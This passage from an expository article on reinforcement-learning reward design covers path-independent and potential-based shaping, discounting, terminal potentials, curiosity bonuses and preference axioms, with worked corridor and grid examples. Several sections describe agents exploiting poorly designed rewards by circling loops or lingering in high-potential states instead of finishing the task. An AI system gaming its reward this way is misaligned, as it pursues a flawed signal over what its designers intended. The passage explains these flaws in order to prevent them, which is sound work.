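
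To test for a potential on such a map, one can ignore the direction of the arrows and subtract a reward whenever the route runs against its arrow. Going from X to exit 1, back to Y, on to exit 2 and back to X gives 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1, so no potential exists. The formula for the number of checks still holds, since four connections minus four states plus 1 is one loop. No agent could walk this loop, so failing the test doesn't mean that an agent can gain reward by going in circles.

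### Rewards that are path independent only in part

Path independence forbids loops that lose reward as well as loops that gain it, but a designer only needs to forbid loops that gain reward to prevent circling. For example, a penalty for each move, including waiting, violates path independence because it creates loops that lose reward, but it never gives the agent an incentive to circle.

The weaker requirement, that no loop earns more than zero, also has a version in terms of potentials. It holds exactly when some Φ satisfies

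R(s, a, s′) ≤ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition. If such a Φ exists, the differences cancel around any loop, so the loop earns at most zero. Conversely, suppose there are no positive loops and the agent can reach every state from s₀. Let Φ(s) be the highest total reward for getting from s₀ to s. Going to s by the best route and then to s′ is one way of reaching s′, and the best way earns at least as much, which gives the inequality.

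In the earlier network of A, B, C and a goal, with a penalty of 2 per move, moving from A to B earns 3, B to A earns −3, B to C earns −4, C to A earns 0 and C to the goal earns 8. The highest total reward for reaching each state from A is 0 for A itself, 3 for B, −1 for C and 7 for the goal. Every move's reward equals the difference between the totals for its two states, except that C to A earns 0 when the difference is 1. The agent loses this missing 1 each time it goes round A→B→C→A.

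We can therefore write any reward without positive loops as a path-independent part minus a non-negative cost for each move. *QPRL* (Hossain and Roy, 2025) makes a similar split for robots on terrain where going uphill costs more than going downhill, or where some moves are irreversible. It learns a potential and a path-dependent remainder. Suppose a climb costs 5 and the descent costs 1. Each move then costs 3, plus 2 for gaining height or minus 2 for losing it. The height terms cancel over a round trip, leaving a total cost of 6.

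### The same test for human comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. They use these choices to train a reward model that scores each answer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the first answer's score minus the second's equals the log odds that people choose the first. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the share who choose the first answer divided by the share who choose the second. They are 0 for an even split, about 0.4 when 60% choose the first answer and about 2 when 88% do.

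Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a set of scores can fit the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, and that the scores are then unique up to a constant (Proposition 1). This is the zero-loop condition again, with items in place of states and compared pairs in place of moves. Anticommutativity holds automatically, since the log odds of choosing B over A are always minus those of choosing A over B. As in the earlier proof, score differences cancel around a loop, and if every loop sums to zero, adding log odds along any path to a fixed item gives the scores. No agent travels round these loops, so a nonzero sum means only that no single score per item can account for the choices.

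Xing uses the proposition to study the effect of limited attention. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because an important difference is hard to notice. In the paper's model, the log odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by the amount of attention given to that comparison, plus any bias. The log odds pass the test if the bias is zero and attention is the same for all pairs, but they generally fail if attention varies.

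In the paper's main example, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but the differences involving A are hard to see. For a small ε, the log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. At ε = 0.4, about 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C and 88% choose B over C, so the majority is right every time. But going from A to C, then to B and back to A gives −ε + 5ε + ε = 5ε, not zero. The best-fitting scores are about 2.67ε for A, 3.33ε for B and 0 for C, which puts B ahead of A. The fit misses each of the three comparisons by 5ε/3, a third of the loop's total.

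Xing also tests real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Xing removes ties, drops pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, and keeps the largest connected group. This leaves 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which gives 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops.

Even if perfect scores existed, random variation in the votes would keep these loops from adding up to exactly zero. To allow for this, the study measures the share of the squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes, that no scores can reproduce, and compares it with the share in 2,000 simulations where fitted scores determined the odds. The share is 4.2% for the real votes. In the simulations, it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty. So the votes seem to contain loops that aren't just noise, although no single loop of three models stands out.

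The evidence that limited attention causes them is weaker. The votes combine many people and many questions, and pooling groups with different tastes can produce the same pattern. Counting each tie as half a win for each side also weakens the result, raising the probability of seeing so large a share by chance from 0.8% to 6%. The misfit is small in any case. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates that using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a possible 1 bit.

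## Discounting, and extra rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Penalizing backward steps fixed the corridor at γ = 1 because the rewards for a forward step and a backward step cancelled. With γ below 1 they don't fully cancel, because the later reward counts for less. An agent that gains 1 and then loses 1 on the next step gets a discounted total of 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9. If the loss comes first, the total is −(1 − γ).

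The profit from such a round trip is small. Repeated forever, it is worth (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 + γ), which is about a half when γ is close to 1. But it grows in proportion to the potentials, and it can change what the agent does. To see where it comes from, split the undiscounted difference in potential into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The second part rewards the agent for being in states where the potential is high. An agent that stays in s′ forever receives (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every move, for a discounted total of Φ(s′).

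Suppose an agent can leave through an exit worth 10, or step to a lookout point and wait there indefinitely. The lookout has potential 20, and the start and the exit have potential 0. If the designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, stepping to the lookout earns 20 and waiting there earns 0, so the agent goes to the lookout and never leaves.

If the designer adds only the first part, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ = 0.9, stepping to the lookout earns 18, but each move of waiting there earns 18 − 20 = −2. Discounted, those losses add up to 0.9 × (−2)/(1 − 0.9) = −18, which cancels the 18 earned by going there. The lookout is worth 0 in total, as it was before the designer added anything, so the agent takes the exit.

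### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

An extra reward that a designer adds to speed up learning is a shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a shaping reward of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential Φ. The terms cancel along a path much as they did without discounting. Over three moves, the shaping rewards add up to

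(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over N moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as N grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent's choices don't affect, so shaping changes the return of every endless path from that state by the same amount. Expected returns therefore change by that amount too, even when the results of actions are random. Policies keep their order, and a policy whose return is 3 below the best remains 3 below it.

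At γ = 1 the term Φ(s_N) doesn't shrink, so the agent at the lookout could keep its 20 forever by never leaving. The undiscounted theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end of the task (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the paper).

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the agent's actions move it around, no other shaping reward is safe. Suppose that from some state the agent can continue in two ways, and that F adds 3 to the return of one and 2 to the other. If the task's own reward favours the second by 0.5, the second is the right choice, but the first wins once the designer adds F. A safe F must therefore give every way of continuing from a state s the same total, V(s). One way of continuing is to move to s′ and go on from there, which earns F(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). Setting this equal to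 V(s) gives

F(s, a, s′) = V(s) − γV(s′)

which is the potential form again, with Φ = −V.

The potential can be any function, but some choices speed up learning more than others. Ideally, Φ(s) would be the highest return the agent can get from s. For every best move, the expected shaped reward plus the discounted future value would then be 0, and the agent could find such a move by looking one step ahead. The designer doesn't know this function but can often guess at it.

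Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did so on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move cost 1 and there was no discounting. An attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise took the agent in a random direction, so heading for the goal brought it about 0.8 cells closer per move. The researchers therefore estimated the best return as

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

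counting distance in horizontal and vertical steps. On a 10×10 grid, for example, the start would have a potential of −18/0.8 = −22.5. In the open part of the grid, heading for the goal then earns an average of −1 + 0.8/0.8 = 0 per move, and heading away earns −2. Without shaping, both earn −1, and the agent can't tell them apart until it has found the goal. The researchers also tried half this potential, which makes the averages −0.5 and −1.5.

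In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state included the flags collected so far, so walking over an old flag did not raise the potential. Ng and colleagues report that potentials like these can reduce learning time substantially.

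### Repairing the corridor

We can repair the original corridor by keeping the 10 for reaching the goal and replacing the 1 for each forward step with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is minus the distance to the goal. A step from cell d toward the goal then earns d − γ(d − 1), and a step away earns d − γ(d + 1).

At γ = 0.96, an agent in cell 1 earns 1 + 10 = 11 for entering the goal. If it steps back to cell 2, it earns 1 − 1.92 = −0.92, and returning earns 2 − 0.96 = 1.04. The round trip earns a discounted total of −0.92 + 0.96 × 1.04 = 0.0784, or 1 − γ². Repeating it forever earns (1 − γ²)/(1 − γ²) = 1, so entering the goal is better by 10 at every γ. The gap is the same without shaping, when entering earns 10 and circling earns 0.

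The table gives this gap, the value of entering the goal minus the value of circling forever, for an agent in cell 1.

| Extra reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.96 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 toward the goal, 0 away | 6.26 | −1.24 | −38.75 |
| 1 toward the goal, −1 away | 11.53 | 11.51 | 11.50 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The undiscounted difference, in the third row, also gets the agent to the goal. It slightly exaggerates the advantage of finishing, because the goal has the highest potential of any state and lingering anywhere else lowers the agent's return. The lookout, by contrast, caused trouble because its potential was higher than the exit's.

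In the repaired corridor, the round trip still earns a positive amount. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), describes the method as guaranteeing that no cycle of states brings a net benefit from shaping. If this refers to the rewards on one lap, it holds only when Φ(s), the potential at the starting state s, is zero or positive, because a lap of L moves earns −(1 − γ^L)Φ(s) from shaping. The agent still has no reason to circle, because shaping adds 1 to the return from cell 1 whatever the agent does, including going straight to the goal. With discounting, then, a loop's total reward has to be compared with what the agent could earn otherwise, because a positive total alone does not show that something is wrong.

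The individual rewards can also look wrong. At γ = 0.99, waiting in cell 30 earns 0.3 per move, more than waiting in cell 3, and beyond cell 99 even a step away from the goal earns a positive reward. But a step toward the goal always earns 2γ more than a step away from the same cell, and the best behaviour still has the highest total reward.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

The proof assumed that the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) vanishes. In an episode that ends after N moves, it doesn't vanish unless the final state has a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent takes the exit with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or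 about 0.1.

A negative potential at the goal has the opposite effect and can make never finishing optimal. Suppose the designer of the corridor sets each cell's potential to minus its distance from a charging point 12 cells beyond the goal. The goal then has potential −12 and cell 1 has −13. Entering the goal from cell 1 earns 10 − 12γ + 13, while circling forever earns 13. If γ is above about 0.83, the agent earns more by never entering the goal. Changing only the goal's potential, to 0, raises the value of entering to 23 and restores the gap of 10 between entering and circling.

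Grześ's remedy for every task is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. At γ = 1, any constant would work if it were the same for all terminal states. With discounting, a nonzero constant would still reward the agent for ending the episode sooner or later than it should.

The problem also arises with several agents. In a game Grześ discusses, two agents each make two moves and end with a shared reward of 10, −10 or 9. They would not settle on −10, because the first agent could switch to the path that leads to 9. But adding a large potential to the final state worth −10 makes that outcome stable.

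Grześ also applies the rule to time limits, so a state where an episode times out counts as terminal and has zero potential in that episode, even if it has its usual potential in others. This is right if the learning algorithm treats the return as ending there, but not if it still includes the next state's estimated value, as many do. With shaping, that estimate is already lower by Φ(s′), and the γΦ(s′) in the last reward offsets this after discounting, so removing the potential but keeping the estimate would introduce an error.

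If terminal states are handled correctly, the theorem holds even for a poor potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials with the help of a model that processes images and text, and improves them during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem still holds when the potential changes in this way. Errors in the model's estimates of how close the agent is to the goal may slow learning, but they can't make the wrong policy optimal.

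### Path independence with discounting

With discounting, the total γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) depends on the number of moves as well as on the first and last states, so routes of two and four moves between the same two states generally earn different amounts even if every reward comes from a potential. Jenner and colleagues therefore call a reward conservative if all infinite paths from the same state have the same return. They prove that this holds exactly when the reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some bounded Φ.

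Since every endless path from s earns −Φ(s), one can find the potential at s by following any such path and reversing the sign of its total. In the repaired corridor, waiting in cell 3 forever earns 3(1 − γ) per move, a discounted total of 3, so Φ is −3 there. With γ below 1 the potential is unique, whereas without discounting one could add any constant to it.

Anticommutativity has a discounted counterpart. If the reward is conservative, going from A to B and back earns γ²Φ(A) − Φ(A), which doesn't depend on B. So every two-move round trip from A must earn the same amount, as must waiting at A for two moves, if the agent can wait. The rewards of 1 and −1 in the corridor violate this condition. From cell 2, stepping toward the goal and back earns 1 − γ, while stepping away and back earns −(1 − γ).

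The local check from the previous section extends this test to all pairs of two-move routes with the same start and end. Jenner and colleagues call the difference between the two routes' discounted returns the curl. A conservative reward has zero curl everywhere, and they prove in Theorem 4 that, on suitable maps, any reward with zero curl everywhere is conservative.

Discounting lets this local check detect a loop around a wall. In the ring of eight cells with its clockwise reward, the check found nothing at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, stepping clockwise and back earns 0.01, and stepping anticlockwise and back earns −0.01. The curl is 0.02, so the reward is not conservative, but this curl is tiny compared with the value of walking clockwise forever, which is 100. When γ is close to 1, a designer who dismisses small curls as rounding errors could miss a loop with a very high return.

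The same paper strengthens the converse that Ng and colleagues proved. They assumed that any action might take the agent from any state to any other, but the designer of a grid task knows that the agent can't jump across the map. Theorem 3 of Jenner and colleagues shows that this knowledge doesn't make other shaping rewards safe. It assumes only that, wherever the agent might move to two different states, different actions could lead to them. A designer who knows the layout of a grid, but not where the walls are or how often moves fail, still has to use a potential to be sure that the best behaviour stays the same.

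The assumption excludes cases where the agent can't affect what happens. Suppose its only action is to toss a coin. A bonus of 1 for heads makes some paths more rewarding than others, so the bonus is not conservative, but it can't change the agent's behaviour.

A wider range of shaping rewards is safe if the designer knows exactly how the task works. At γ = 0.9, for example, walking straight to the goal is still the best policy even with the original corridor reward of 1 per forward step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But the designer's knowledge has to stay correct. If someone raises γ to 0.96, the corridor reward is no longer safe.

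Jenner and colleagues also show how to split any reward function on a finite map into a potential part, which they call a gradient, and a remainder with zero divergence. If all states and moves have equal weight, the divergence at a state is the sum of the rewards on the moves out of it minus γ times the sum on the moves into it. For example, a map might have one state and two buttons, which give rewards of 10 and 4 and leave the agent where it is. Each move both leaves and enters the same state, so the divergence is (1 − γ) times the sum of the two rewards, which is zero only if the rewards add up to zero. The potential part is therefore 7 for each button, and the remainders are 3 and −3. At γ = 0.9, the 7s come from a potential of −70, and the agent's choice depends only on the remainders.

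The remainder contains everything that can influence the agent, including the reward for its real task, because a conservative reward alone gives the agent no preference between policies. This split therefore doesn't separate a safe part of the reward from a part that causes loops. In the ring of eight cells, the rewards out of each cell add up to 0, and so do the rewards into it, so the whole reward is remainder.

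The split helps compare reward functions. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping may assign very different rewards, but they always have the same remainder. This remainder is the smallest reward function equivalent to them, as measured by the weighted sum of squares.

### Starting values and the size of potentials

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not how quickly an agent finds them. Wiewiora showed exactly how shaping affects learning in one common family of algorithms. These algorithms still adjust their estimates of future return after each move, but they keep a separate estimate, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. Q-learning adjusts each Q-value toward the reward r plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

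Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). In the first learner, the gap between the target and the current estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

In the second, the two estimates already include Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so the gap is the same. Given the same experiences, the learners make the same updates. Their estimates in state s always differ by Φ(s) for every action, so all the usual methods of choosing actions give both learners the same probabilities.

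In the corridor, the second learner would start with an estimate of −3 for both actions in cell 3. At γ = 0.96, a step away from the goal has a target of 0.96 × (−4) = −3.84, which lowers the estimate for that action. A step toward the goal has a target of −1.92, which raises it. The learner therefore prefers moving toward the goal before it has seen the goal. The starting values matter less as it learns from actual rewards, which fits the theorem that shaping can't change the final result.

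Poor starting values can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have deterministic results, the growth is only polynomial. A bad potential can therefore make learning much slower without changing which policies are optimal.

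Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a perfect potential may be of little use if it doesn't suit the agent's starting estimates. They used the highest possible return from each cell of a 25×25 grid as its potential. The agent learned quickly when its estimates all started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps.

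The reason is that if every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises a move's estimate only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When Q₀ is too high, the estimates for even the best moves fall, and the agent has to try everything else first. When Q₀ is too low, the estimate for the first poor move the agent makes can rise, and the agent repeats it. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for every move between such states. The right value is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task's ordinary reward per move.

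In their grid tests with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only agents with the matching b found the best route within 250,000 steps. The results were more mixed when each move earned −1 instead. At γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the matching b is then 1, which lowers the non-terminal potentials by 20. Because terminal potentials must stay at 0, ending an episode could bring a large extra reward, even if the time limit ended it. Some of the five runs learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

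Making the potentials larger doesn't solve the problem. If the goal is worth 1 and the cell before it has potential 3, entering the goal earns 1 − 3 = −2. Staying outside earns less in the long run, but the agent's value estimates don't yet reflect this when it first finds the goal. With Q₀ = 0 and no other rewards, Müller and Kudenko find that the potentials should lie between 0 and the value of the goal.

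Discounting can also give small steps a reward of the wrong sign. At γ = 0.95, a rise in potential from 0.80 to 0.84 earns 0.95 × 0.84 − 0.80 = −0.002, so the agent loses reward for making progress. With negative potentials, small steps backward can earn a positive reward, as they did beyond cell 99 of the corridor. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making potentials grow exponentially with progress. If the base is 32 and b suits the starting values, any step that covers more than about 1.5% of the full range earns a reward of the right sign at γ = 0.95, wherever the agent is.

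### Teaching a robot to run

Most tests of potential-based shaping use grids or other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot with ten controlled leg joints to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward was mainly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for faults such as jerky movement. They then added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.60 metres and moving the legs symmetrically. In one version, the robot received these rewards directly at every step. In another, they served as potentials, so the robot gained reward only when its posture improved and lost reward when it got worse.

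Over ten runs of each version, potentials made learning only slightly faster, but more consistent. The variance of the final basic reward between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with neither. The clearest benefit of potentials was that their weights needed less careful tuning. When the researchers varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the robots with potentials performed about equally well across this range. With large direct rewards, robots concentrated on posture at the expense of running.

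The robots with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target, while those with potentials averaged 0.639 metres. The larger gap with potentials is expected, because they only guide learning. If the height mattered in itself, it would belong in the task's own reward.

The experiment did not test the theorem exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that learning became unstable when they used γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while keeping the learning algorithm's discount factor at 0.99. By the split at the start of this section, their term equals proper shaping plus 0.01·Φ(s′) at every step. The robots trained with potentials therefore still received a direct reward for posture, but at only a hundredth of the potential's weight. That reward may be small enough to explain why the results look so much like those the theorem predicts.

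### Potentials for curiosity

When the designer doesn't know what a good potential would be, a common alternative is to give the agent a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus for a given state depends on what the agent has seen before, so it isn't a difference of fixed potentials, and it can change the best policy. For example, an agent may stay in front of a source of random noise, such as a television showing static, because there is always something new to see. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, also warns that an uncorrected bonus can favour novelty over completing the task.

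One repair, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all on the last move, so they add nothing to the return, whatever the agent does. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) tested it on a long grid beside a cliff. Most agents kept falling off, but those with PBIM began to do better near the end of training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports a later test on a long cliff, in which agents with no curiosity bonus did about as well as the best of the repaired methods, so that test gives little evidence of whether the repair is useful.

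*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM on a much harder task, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent without a curiosity bonus rarely finds any reward. The agent trained with PBIM never scored a point. PBIM cancels the bonuses with a penalty on the last move, and because that move comes late, discounting shrinks the penalty, so PBIM has to make it larger. At γ = 0.99, cancelling bonuses worth 1 at the start requires a penalty of about 150 after 500 moves and about 23,000 after 1,000. Penalties of this size stopped the agent from learning.

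A more general method takes each bonus back after a fixed delay. The shortest delay, one move, worked best but still did worse than plain curiosity. Leaving the best behaviour unchanged may conflict with encouraging exploration. Until the agent finds some of the game's own reward, it can learn only from the bonus, and a bonus that always adds up to the same total gives it no lasting reason to explore. A third method avoids this by giving the bonus in full at first and reducing it to zero by the middle of training. Agents trained this way did well early on, but their scores dropped as the bonus ran out and never recovered.

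Forbes and colleagues propose letting the total bonus depend on the agent's actions, as long as it doesn't change which action is best. Their method estimates the game reward and the bonus that will follow from each action. It lowers the bonus if a worse action would otherwise come out ahead, and raises it if a better action would otherwise fall behind. All the versions they tested scored higher than plain curiosity on average, and the difference was statistically significant for a version that introduced the correction gradually. The proof that this preserves the best policies assumes accurate estimates, which an agent doesn't have early in training. Using a potential preserves the best policies without any estimates, but in this game it also removed most of the bonus's usefulness.

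## What path-independent rewards can and cannot ask for

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a designer's preferences and work out which rewards can represent them. The designer compares finite paths and gambles between paths, such as an even chance of a short route and a long one. They assume the designer's preferences meet the four classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which include being able to compare any two gambles and never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A designer who meets these conditions has a utility function u, which gives every path a number, and prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility.

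These conditions allow any numbers, so a designer could rank the left fork above the right after arriving by road and reverse that ranking after arriving by boat. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then consider three further axioms, each stronger than the last.

| Axiom added | Utility of a path | Numbers the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | One per path |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × utility of the rest | Two per transition |
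| Additivity | Sum of the rewards r(t) | One per transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | One per state |

Here t is the path's first transition, r(t) is its reward and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies everything after it.

Preferences are memoryless if how the agent reached a state doesn't affect how it ranks what it might do next. Ordinary discounting is memoryless, with m equal to γ everywhere. A door that earns nothing but doubles all later prizes also fits the definition, because doubling every prize doesn't change which one is better. If the agent loops through this door n times before collecting a prize of 10, it gets 10 × 2ⁿ. So under memoryless preferences, a loop can be worth repeating even if every reward on it is zero.

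Additivity rules out the doubling door. Take a prize worth 5 and two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings the door followed by the prize, and tails brings nothing. In the second, heads brings the door alone, and tails brings the prize alone. Each gamble includes the door half the time and the prize half the time, so under additivity the designer must be indifferent between them. But with the doubling door, the first gamble averages 5 and the second averages 2.5. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a comparison like this to prove that m must be 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards.

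*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers both cases with a single axiom. Each transition has a factor between 0 and 1, and putting that transition before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by the factor. Additivity is the case where every factor is 1. Allowing factors above 1 gives memorylessness, which also covers the doubling doors.

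### Preferences that depend only on where a path ends

Path-obliviousness means additivity plus the condition that any two paths with the same start and end are equally good. If there is a state s₀ from which the agent can reach every state, a designer's preferences are path-oblivious exactly when the utility of a path is φ(end) − φ(start) for some potential φ.

In outline, the proof first uses additivity to get a reward for each transition. The other condition makes these rewards path independent, and summing them from s₀ gives φ, as in the earlier construction. For the converse, differences in φ add up along a path, and moving the starting point changes the utility of all the paths in a comparison by the same amount, so their order is unchanged. The potential is unique up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant.

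Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a hiker cares only about the height gained between start and finish, but values a climb of 200 metres at more than twice a climb of 100. Routes with the same start and end are equally good, but the 200-metre climb is worth less if we count it as two climbs of 100 metres, so no potential can represent these values.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess, which these preferences fit, with gymnastics, where they leave out how the gymnast performs. Checkmate in 20 moves and checkmate in 60 are both wins. A floor routine starts and ends with the gymnast standing on the mat, so if the state records only the gymnast's position, φ(end) − φ(start) is about the same for a perfect routine, a poor one and standing still. An additive reward could score each element, but if the judges gave less credit for repeating a somersault, the state would have to record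 which ones the gymnast had already done. The paper groups freestyle swimming with chess, but that is right only if the state includes the clock. Otherwise the winner and the last swimmer to touch the wall end in the same state.

### Why a goal needs an end

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe agents with path-oblivious preferences as goal-seeking. This seems to conflict with Jenner and colleagues' result that a bounded conservative reward gives every endless path from a state s the same return, −Φ(s), when γ is below 1. An agent with no other reward then has no goal to pursue, because all policies are equally good.

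The two results don't conflict because they concern different paths. The formula φ(end) − φ(start) applies to finite paths, and different choices can lead to different end states. An endless path has no end state to compare. With discounting, the end state of a path of N moves contributes γ^N·Φ(s_N). If γ is 0.9 and the end state has potential 10, this contribution is about 3.5 after 10 moves and 0.0003 after 100.

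Suppose the goal has potential 10, every other cell has potential 0, and there is no other reward. At γ = 0.9, entering the goal earns 9. If the task continues, the losses from staying there cancel this gain, as they did at the lookout. If the episode ends at the goal, the agent avoids those losses and keeps the 9. Grześ treated a nonzero potential at the end of an episode as an error because it changes the task. Here the potential defines the task, and its nonzero value at the end makes the goal worth reaching.

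The result about endless paths also requires the potential to be bounded, which it always is when the number of states is finite. Jenner and colleagues give an example with two paths that lead away from a starting point forever, where each move earns 1 on the first path and 0 on the second. No two different finite paths share both a start and an end, so the reward is path independent, but the first path is clearly better. Any potential that fits both paths must grow without limit, fast enough to offset the discounting.

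There is another way to reconcile discounting with a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use no discount factor, but they note that a designer can imitate one by ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after each move. Every path is then finite, though its length is random. The chance that it stops after move k is (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so an agent with path-oblivious preferences has an expected utility of

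(1 − γ)[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …] − φ(s₀)

An agent that might stop at any moment does best by spending its time in states with high potential. If it stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, where γ is the discount factor, its expected gain in potential equals the discounted return from rewards of φ(s′) − φ(s). This is why such rewards drew the agent to the lookout.

*World Potential Model* (2026) includes a similar sum in its return, with a factor ρ in place of γ and a fixed last step. It compares a path whose three states have potentials of 1, 1 and 1 with a path whose states have potentials of 0, 0 and 1. The first path scores 1 and the second scores ρ². They tie at ρ = 1, as path-obliviousness requires, but at ρ = 0.9 the second path scores 0.81, so the agent gains by making progress early and keeping it.

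### Loops the designer wants

In a finite world with no terminal states, where each action has one certain result, an agent that always takes the same action in the same state ends up in a loop forever, whether its policy is good or bad. If there are n states, the start and the first n moves make n + 1 visits, so the agent must visit some state twice. After the second visit, it does what it did after the first, so it repeats the same moves. The loop begins after fewer than n moves and may be as short as staying in one state.

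The designer can't avoid loops in such a world and can only choose which loop should give the most reward. At γ = 1, a path-independent reward can't favor one loop over another, because every loop gives a total reward of zero. The agent's total reward never exceeds the largest difference between two potentials, so its average reward per move tends to zero under every policy.

Such a reward can still make some places better to stop than others. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some move onward, its expected total is always at least as large. Going to the lookout and waiting there therefore beats waiting at the start. But if two agents go back and forth between potentials 0 and 1, and one starts a move later, each is ahead on every other move, so the test can't rank them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that the lead may change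 for a long time, but it has to settle eventually for the test to rank two policies.

A designer who wants a robot to patrol, or a runner to do laps, therefore needs a reward that isn't path independent. The clockwise reward on the ring of eight cells suits a guard robot well. The robot gains by doing laps, but because the reward is anticommutative, it gains nothing by pacing between two cells. If the designer gave 1 for a move in either direction, pacing would earn as much per move as patrolling.

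Adding a lap count to the state makes the patrol reward path independent again, because a lap no longer returns the agent to the same state. The potential is the number of clockwise steps taken so far minus the number of anticlockwise steps, and it has no upper bound.

Suppose the guard may patrol in either direction but shouldn't pace back and forth. With discounting, no reward on the eight cells can express this. If patrolling clockwise and patrolling anticlockwise are both optimal from every cell, then both moves are optimal in every cell, so an agent that alternates between them is also optimal. Abel and colleagues give a similar two-state example, in which the agent should take different actions in the two states but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. Bowling and colleagues show that this preference violates their own axiom. The designer can solve the guard's problem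 by adding the direction of the last move to the state.

If the designer wants one particular policy and already knows it, a suitable reward always exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest giving 1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. In a deterministic world with finitely many states and no end, this makes the policy's loop a positive loop that earns 1 per move. Bowling and colleagues are unhappy with defining goals by behaviour this way, because it leaves the agent little to work out beyond carrying out the policy.

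A loop that the designer wants can also earn too much reward. At γ = 1, enough extra laps will outweigh any finite penalty, including one for injuring someone. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a designer who thinks one outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify even a tiny increase in its probability. They show that no single number can represent these preferences. The reward needs two parts, and the agent compares the second only when the first is tied. A guard with this reward would minimise the risk of injury first and use laps only to choose between equally safe options.

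### Money pumps

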